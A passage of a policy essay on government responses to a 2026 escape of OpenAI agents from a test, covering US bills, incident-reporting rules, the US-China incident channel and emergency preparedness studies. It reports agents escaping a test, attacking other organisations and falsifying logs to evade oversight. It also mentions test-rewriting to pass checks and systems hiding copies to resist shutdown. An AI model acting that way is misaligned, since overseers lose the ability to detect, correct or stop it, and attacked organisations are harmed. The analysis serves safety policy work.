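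Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed its daily revenue from the system. The largest developers might tolerate the lower fine for a while.

### Whether it would have covered the attack

Anadolu pointed out that the July attack might not have triggered the Act. The Act counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The Act also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, which excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised the same doubt.

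Government lawyers could reply that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But "other structured testing" has no such limit, and a company facing a shutdown order would surely cite that phrase. The exclusion is useful because it lets companies provoke bad behaviour in tests without treating every result as an emergency. Congress could keep that benefit by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

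To order a shutdown, a government also has to know which company is running the agents. Hugging Face's disclosure pointed to an AI agent, but OpenAI did not confirm that the agent was its own until five days later. OpenAI's technical report indicates that the company did not work this out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A kill switch is of little use while a company doesn't know that its agents are attacking someone, and a company that does know will usually want to stop them anyway. The power to order a shutdown is therefore mainly useful when a company refuses to act or disagrees about the danger. Requiring companies to keep a working off switch is probably more valuable, because it would also help a company that wants to stop its model but would otherwise be unable to.

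The triggers are too narrow because the secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, even if one was obviously imminent. They are also too broad, since "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its own faulty program passes. Companies would probably either report thousands of trivial events or decide for themselves which ones counted. The Act also sets no expiry date for an order, so a company would depend on the secretary or the courts to end it.

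Homeland Security would be unable to control some AI systems. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers, and the department would have little power over a foreign developer.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but respondents probably had no view on who should order a shutdown or when. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies able to stop their agents will be able to use them for more demanding work. That seems plausible, and it is a good argument for the technical requirement even if Congress never agrees on the emergency power.

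### The audit bill before and after July

The FRONTIER Act is the best place to see what the events of July changed, because its June and July versions are both public. Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarized the June version in its *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* and the July version in its *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, compares the two in detail.

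| | June discussion draft | Bill of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Audits | By a government-licensed auditor, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly for large developers, plus continuing review by a licensed auditor for the very largest |
| Emergency orders | None | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model |
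| State laws | No state laws on AI model development for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, with no end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Funding | $100 million a year for the responsible office, 2027–2029 | None for the new office |

The attack clearly helped the sponsors argue for the bill, but there is little evidence that it changed the text. The biggest addition, the emergency power, already appears in the July summary, whose file name is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. The drafters may have been reacting to Hugging Face's disclosure five days earlier, to the Anthropic shutdown, or to comments on the June draft. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credits the changes to researchers, experts and civil society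 groups. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, instead cited that week's breakout as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Unlike Lieu's, the emergency power would cover a model that a company was still developing or using only internally, so it would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model. It would also let the secretary act before any harm occurred. It is also better drafted because it limits how the power can be used. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing.

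But the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The theft of some data and credentials falls far below that. The reporting duty would have applied more easily, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt. But it would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly a day after finding out. The more serious delay came earlier, when the company failed to notice what its agents had done. A rule on monitoring agents during tests would have addressed that delay more directly.

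The Canary Institute welcomes the bill in its post but lists serious gaps. The new office could not issue subpoenas or demand documents. Its head would have no Senate confirmation and no budget, and the Commerce Secretary could remove them at will. Only the auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to alert the secretary to an imminent danger. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that officials could raise the threshold for coverage but never lower it, which is a strange choice if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

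Industry also objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state law.

The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make an order from the Commerce Secretary the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both as written, the two departments might have to settle during an emergency which one was in charge. American officials found similar confusion in their 2019 pandemic exercise.

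### The White House and the autumn bills

The administration had been fighting AI regulation long before the attack. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier models. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

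The attack did not change this position. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later Trump dismissed these calls and said it was a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House then had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

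On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding the AI agents on an organisation's network, checking who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares this to a driver's licence for agents. Lawler presents it as an alternative to slowing AI down, arguing that "A pause is not a safeguard." Such standards could help a company in Hugging Face's position spot an intruder, but they would do little to keep agents inside a developer's test.

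Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill. Senate leaders were also reworking an AI safety bill from November 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of the bills to advance.

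On 29 September Trump met AI executives, who signed an accord on safety. It calls for "layers of controls and audits" inside companies. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The accord takes the idea of outside audits from the bills but omits the provisions that would make an audit hard to evade, such as licensed auditors, fines and a duty to report to the government.

The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, while Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, recommended placing outside evaluators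 inside companies while the companies develop and use their models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing consumer protection and negligence law could already apply to some of these cases, but that hacking laws might not, because prosecutors must prove intent. Ohm's point about intent is a good argument for a new liability law, since an agent's developer may not have intended the attack.

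| Measure | Earliest known text or announcement | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 2 June, within a larger draft | In House committees, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 13 July | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Warner's testing proposal | Before 21 July | Not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Not law |
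| Hawley's liability bill | 29 September | Not law |
| White House accord | 29 September | Signed and voluntary |

The companies restricted their own models more than the government did. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September, after its agents had got around other controls, it said it would pause training and much other work with its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. The pauses were expensive, so they shouldn't be dismissed as publicity. But OpenAI decided what to pause and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and a competitor that disagrees doesn't have to stop.

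### A policy window or a rise in attention

Congress had proposals to work with. The audit bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress, and the Kill Switch Act was ready before the public knew about the attack. On 6 August Lieu said that Congress needed to pass his bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). More than three months later it was still in its first committee. By comparison, Chernobyl's neighbours agreed on two treaties in five months, and Congress passed the drug amendments of 1962 less than three months after Frances Kelsey's story appeared. Other laws have taken much longer, so the delay alone doesn't show that the attempt has failed.

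The attack was a weak focusing event compared with those disasters. A company that few voters used lost some data, and the public had no victims to identify with. Lawmakers also had not reached consensus on a federal framework for AI, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on the day Lieu introduced his bill, and the attack led to more proposals but no agreement. The greatest obstacle was probably the president. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and the bank rescue for administrations that had asked for them, but this administration preferred a promise from the companies.

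From July to October, the change looks like a rise in attention, which the November midterm elections may have turned into something more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have cared more about electricity prices than about escaped agents. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

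In Kingdon's terms, both the problem stream and the politics stream have now changed, but the obstacles remain. Senate Democrats will still need four Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Similar disputes over jurisdiction hindered the plan for a homeland security department in 2001. But more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly and inform Congress's response.

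Congress can move on AI when party leaders agree. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset added momentum to several bills on AI chip exports. Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The restrictions had not passed by 1 December either, but they had both leaders' support and a place in that bill, while the Kill Switch Act had neither.

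The election has also given Republicans a reason to pass the audit bill quickly, while Democrats can expect a version closer to their own if they wait until January. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The article's figure of $100 million a year for a federal AI centre matches the June draft, not the bill of 23 July. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

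## Government emergency plans for AI incidents

Neither House bill had passed by the start of December 2026, so American officials would have to handle another escape like July's with existing plans and laws. An emergency plan should settle whom companies must notify, who leads the response, and what that person may legally order. Governments have made the most progress on notification, much as they did after Chernobyl.

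### Reporting duties

The main American reporting law is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that develops a frontier model has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The June draft of the House audit bill used the same deadlines.

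The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing. A code of practice from July 2025 sets reporting deadlines for the general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the binding AI Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

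Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026, which is probably right. But the EU amended the Act in July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems were delayed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the delay includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until late 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for an escape like July's, appear to have kept their dates.

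| Rule | Covers | Deadline for reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
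| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems | 15 days at most | Probably little effect before December 2027 |

The event that triggers the duty to report matters more than the deadline. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to harm. The developer may notice the theft at once but never learn what the thieves did with the model, so the duty to report might never begin.

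July's attack is a borderline case under SB 53. Most of the law's triggers don't apply because nobody was injured. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company in OpenAI's position could still dispute whether the deception was serious enough for the law to apply.

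Other thresholds are clear but very high, such as SB 53's more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for banks, which combine several smaller measures. A computer failure may count as major if, for instance, it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. Such figures are a better model for AI than a death count because a company can check them while the failure is still going on.

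### Who would lead the response

No federal law seems to name a lead agency for an AI emergency, so it is unclear who in Washington would take charge once a report arrived. The two House bills would each give a different department the power to restrict a model. SB 53 reports go to California's state government. When federal officials wanted to shut down two Anthropic models, they used an export law. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan dealt with incident response. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the plan recommended a trusted body through which companies and agencies could share sensitive information about threats.

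*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a crisis scenario used in exercises by RAND, an American research institute. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and had to recommend a response to AI systems that had gone rogue. Such an exercise is good practice in choosing between options, but it can't show whether any agency is able to carry out the chosen option, which was Kennedy's problem with the Air Force.

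The Future Society, a policy group, brought 36 experts together in London in December 2025, and several doubted that anyone had practised. Many organisations have response plans for AI, they said, but have never tested them, and some staff had their training so long ago that they no longer remember it. (The group's report lists points that gathered notable support, not a consensus.)

Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one that could strike suddenly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. An unprecedented AI accident can easily drop out of the planning because there is no record from which to calculate its likelihood.

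In the National Capabilities Assessment, the Cabinet Office checks what the government could do in an emergency. The 2026 round covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time a team looked for weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only active process in Britain for preparing for a sudden AI emergency, but the government has not named a body to work out what such an emergency would require across departments. The AI Security Institute has technical experts but can't give orders to companies. Ministers could probably make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they chose not to use in 2020, but someone would still have to tell them what to switch off and where.

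The EU has the clearest legal power. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But this power is meant for taking unsafe products off the market, and it would probably be too slow to stop an AI agent that was already spreading. It also does nothing about copies on computers outside Europe.

### China's four phases

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring and issuing warnings, responding, and repairing the damage. Officials have used the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security among the dangers to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

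In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Suppose attackers plant a backdoor in a chatbot. The company that runs it should already have prepared for such an attack. Automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs should alert staff, who should then deal with the backdoor quickly. Once the service is back to normal, the company should review how well it responded.

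On paper, China's system is the most orderly of the four. But Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures that would take effect when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025. Under it, a model that crosses a "yellow line" requires extra precautions, and crossing a "red line" can stop its development or release.

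According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines leave most of the work to the company that provides the service. That makes sense for a backdoor in a chatbot, but much less sense for an agent that has left the company's servers. Clarke would also ask whether anyone has rehearsed the four phases for AI, since a good record with earthquakes doesn't show that they would work against software.

### The US-China incident channel

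On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

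Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue had been established, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

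Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be if an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. He thought both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

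The United States doesn't yet meet Triolo's first condition, because it has no federal duty to report AI incidents. Even with one, each government would have to judge for itself whether an incident was serious enough to mention. Italy's expert objected to the same weakness in the Chernobyl convention. Governments might be more tempted to stay silent about an AI incident than a nuclear one, since a warning could reveal what their country's best models can do.

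A basic telephone line between Washington and Beijing could still be useful. If a Chinese hospital lost its computers and the evidence pointed to American servers, an American official could explain that the attack was an accident before Beijing decided to retaliate. Allies need warnings too, which a line to Beijing wouldn't provide. VOA also reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, a close American ally.

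### When an incident should go to other governments

Gomez and colleagues have proposed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it is within scope, since existing rules may exclude some uses of AI, such as military ones. Some incidents are then reported straight to other governments, even if no one has been hurt: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

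For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and judges them all together. The assessor then rates the harm on a five-level scale and considers whether containing it requires help from other countries. Harm at level 4 or 5 that also crosses borders leads to an "escalate" decision, and governments coordinate a response. A less serious incident, including a near miss that caused no harm, can lead to an "alert" if it reveals a danger to others. The assessor discards the rest. Whether the damage can be undone is a separate criterion.

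The team tested the criteria on ten incidents in a walkthrough modelled on tabletop exercises. Five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. They worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. In one case, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so the case reached "escalate" only because the assessors could group the images.

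Ongoing harm is even harder to plan for. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alert threshold low enough to include these cases would be crossed every week, but with a higher one governments may miss a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set limit.

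These results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because the people who designed the criteria also ran the test, without an independent list of right answers. July's attack would probably have been reported straight to other governments as a loss of control, although OpenAI didn't need their help to end it. One unnecessary warning takes only a few telephone calls, but if companies' tests often produce small escapes, officials abroad may stop answering. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that no trigger works unless it's clear who holds the necessary data at each stage.

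### What studies of preparedness found

Akash Wasil and colleagues did the earliest of the main studies in 2024. They reviewed how well the US federal government could detect and respond to a model escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users getting past safeguards to make biological weapons. The study predates both SB 53 and the RAISE Act and is now mostly of historical interest.

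In July 2025, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing a loss of control incident, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently when tested. The study also warned that firewalls and other ordinary security tools might not be enough to contain an escaped system.

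Some of these gaps have narrowed. California has since introduced mandatory reporting, which the study recommended that governments consider. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed seven warning signs, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. But the earlier study's finding on detection still applied in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done.

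In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, published a report on AI security incidents on 25 September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report's warning that major incidents, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or deliberate misuse, are becoming more likely as AI grows more powerful and more widely used. Britain's risk register seems hard to reconcile with that warning, since disruption of the power grid would be an acute emergency however officials classify the underlying risk.

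These studies mostly assess whether a government would be ready to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) examines what the government would do, and recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist. An accident might involve many agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow. It should end once the agents are disconnected from each other, so the best response is an automatic circuit breaker, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. A system that resists might leave hidden copies of itself on other devices. Officials would have to escalate step by step and make sure the copies were gone before reconnecting anything.

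The early steps include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Later ones include shutting down networks and data centres and, in the worst case, cutting off electricity, which could kill a great many people. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends stronger backup supplies of food, medicine and power, partly so that leaders would dare to order a shutdown. This is sensible, and these supplies would help in other disasters too. But the framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification, and a leader who isn't sure that an AI system is responsible will not turn off the power.

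### A test of many capabilities against many scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues object that each of these studies examines one kind of threat in depth and does not cover the others. In their August 2026 pilot, they try to identify which government capabilities would be useful across many different emergencies, without predicting which one will happen.

The team starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each threat, it chooses three questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI is in a few hands or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The team then collects scenarios to cover the eight combinations, however unlikely they seem. This is meant to avoid a lopsided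 list, such as an American set of 15 national planning scenarios in which 12 were about terrorism. Where several scenarios fit one combination, the team picks the most severe.

A capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models", and the team listed 65 of them. Raters compare each capability with each scenario. They first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
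- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They then score effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. A 3 for side effects means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the original problem.

A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. The table applies this rule to two capabilities in three scenarios, using invented scenarios and ratings. Both capabilities are applicable in all three.

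| Invented scenario | Cutting off a deployed model | A lead agency that can assemble the responders |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on its developer's servers attacks other companies | Effectiveness 3, side effects 1: counts | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1: counts |
| Criminals attack hospitals with a model they have downloaded | Effectiveness 1, side effects 1: does not count | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1: counts |
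| A model that thousands of clinics depend on sabotages one customer | Effectiveness 3, side effects 3: does not count | Effectiveness 2, side effects 1: counts |
| No-regret count | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The cut-off fails in the second scenario because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and in the third because it would harm patients at all the other clinics. The lead agency helps in every scenario, though it never solves the problem alone.

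Another rule counts only decisive capabilities, those that score 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Under that rule the cut-off still counts once but the lead agency drops to zero, so the cut-off now ranks above it. Other rules are limited to capabilities that score 1 for side effects, to capabilities that nothing else could replace, or to scenarios that threaten human survival.

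Similarly, in the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could perhaps start on them before deciding how much risk to accept. But under the decisive rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models came first with 32 percent.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and all but one of those 13 would generally need preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of them at once. None of the required capabilities had a substitute, so by the raters' definition the response would fail if any one were missing. In 62 percent of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but couldn't improvise it. For cyberattacks the figure was 36 percent, presumably because governments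 already have people who deal with them.

Mengesha and colleagues call these results illustrative. At most two people rated each capability, all the raters were from the research team, and there is little evidence about what would work in an emergency that has never happened. Choosing the more severe scenarios probably also makes governments look less prepared. The figure of 12 depends on the raters being right that nothing else would do, and people judging a plan on paper may underestimate how well governments can improvise. In 2020 the UK government replaced most of its influenza strategy within weeks, though at great cost.

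The no-regret rule also favours broad capabilities over specific ones. "Institutional mobilisation" unsurprisingly ranks high, since it helps in almost any emergency, but a minister can't learn from that whom to hire. The paper's own advice is more practical. It recommends that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check which companies and foreign regulators that institution could call on. Both steps require few resources. The pilot doesn't cover triggers, however, so it can suggest which capabilities a government should have but not when to use them.

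## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The ratings in that pilot were guesses about emergencies that nobody has lived through. The table below covers real cases, but only a dozen. The times run from the event, or from the news of it, to the decision. The last column is a judgement that others could fairly dispute.

| Event | What was ready | Time to adoption | What governments adopted | Fit with the problem |
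|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Food and drug bill from 1933 | 8 months | The bill, plus proof of safety before sale | Good, thanks to a clause added after the deaths |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Bill to lower drug prices | Under 3 months | Proof that drugs work, and rules for human trials | Poor for the main rule, good for the trial rules |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines | 5 months | Treaties on warning and assistance | Partial: nothing on reactor safety until 1994 |
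| Port Arthur, 1996 | Report from 1990 | 12 days | Ban on most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Good |
| 11 September 2001 | Surveillance proposals, some already rejected | 45 days | PATRIOT Act | Good on sharing information, poor on bulk records |
| 11 September 2001 | Plan for a homeland security agency | 14 months | A larger department | Partial: left out the CIA and the FBI |
| Lehman's failure, 2008 | Ten-page list of options | 18 days | $700 billion fund | Good for banks, poor for homeowners |
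| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Background-check bill | Failed after 4 months | No new federal law | Poor |
| COVID-19 in South Korea | Emergency approval for tests | 15 days from the first case | A company's test | Good |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Influenza plan and draft bill | 11 weeks from the genome's release | Coronavirus Act | Partial |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Two House bills | Neither passed by December | Voluntary accord, after 10 weeks | Weak |
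| No sudden event (Kigali Amendment, 2016) | Draft amendments from 2009 | 7 years | Cuts in HFCs | Good |

### Four possible explanations

Having a text ready doesn't explain why some reforms passed and others didn't, because supporters had one in every case, including the two where the legislation stalled. It doesn't explain speed well either. Australia's gun agreement grew out of a report that governments had neglected for six years, and the American bank rescue grew out of a memo with no details, yet both were among the fastest decisions. A ready text better explains what the reforms contained. In the summer of 1962, Congress would hardly have required proof that drugs work if Kefauver had not already been pushing for it. After Chernobyl, drafters copied existing guidelines so closely that they kept the main flaw.

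Prepared texts also tend to lack the provisions that best fit the emergency. Officials wrote the 1938 rule on proof of safety, most of the 1962 rules on human trials and the 2020 British powers over gatherings after the trouble had started, and all of these fitted the emergency better than the older text around them. The gaps probably arise because people draft laws for the last problem, or for the one they care about most. A finished bill may therefore help partly by giving its drafters time to write provisions that nobody had thought of.

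Officials took many of the quickest actions under legal powers they already held, so they did not have to win a vote first. Examples include the guarantees for money market funds and bank debt in 2008, England's lockdown, and the shutdown of two Anthropic models under an export law. But officials often leave such powers unused. Tasmania's police minister could have banned some rapid-fire guns at any time in the five years before Port Arthur. Emergency powers can also do harm, as when the FDA's rules kept hospital laboratories from testing for COVID-19. And an existing power can let a leader put off a larger reform, as Bush did with his homeland security office.

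The number of people able to block a measure explains the background-check vote of 2013, when 54 senators were not enough. It does badly with Australia, where nine governments had to agree, and with the Chernobyl treaties, which the Cold War rivals negotiated together. There is broader evidence against it too. In *Policymaking in times of crisis*, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) introduce 14 new studies, one of which compares how 80 countries made policy during the pandemic. Its authors, Shafi and Mallinson, expected federations and countries with many parties to change policy more erratically, in long pauses and sudden jumps, because more people can hold things up. The pattern turned out to be much the same everywhere. Federations did have significantly higher death rates, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying out their decisions than making them. (Governments imposed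 many pandemic measures by executive order, so potential blockers may have had less to block than usual.)

How much the people who can block a measure stand to lose from it seems to matter more than how many of them there are. That would explain why governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents but not the Swiss amendment on old reactors. This explanation can easily become circular, because after a bill fails, anyone can conclude that somebody stood to lose too much. To test it properly, a researcher would have to list the likely losers before the vote.

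Agreement on the cause of a crisis helps to explain why Chernobyl produced treaties quickly and COVID-19 did not. But people can agree on who or what did the harm and still disagree about what would have prevented it, as they did after Sandy Hook, where everyone knew who had fired the shots. Congress can also pass a law before the cause is fully understood. It passed the PATRIOT Act long before anybody had established why the FBI and the CIA missed the hijackers. Agreement on the cause may have more effect on how well a law addresses the problem than on whether it passes, although it did not make the drug law of 1962 address the problem any better.

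Only some crises unite the public. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study by Cavari and Efrat, who used 19 national polls in Israel from April 2022 to April 2024. When the government announced in January 2023 that it would limit the independence of the courts, people's reactions depended heavily on their party and their trust in the government. After the Hamas attack in October 2023, neither made much difference. An AI incident could resemble either case, depending on whether people see an outside threat or a quarrel about their own companies and government.

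### Chatham House's three crises

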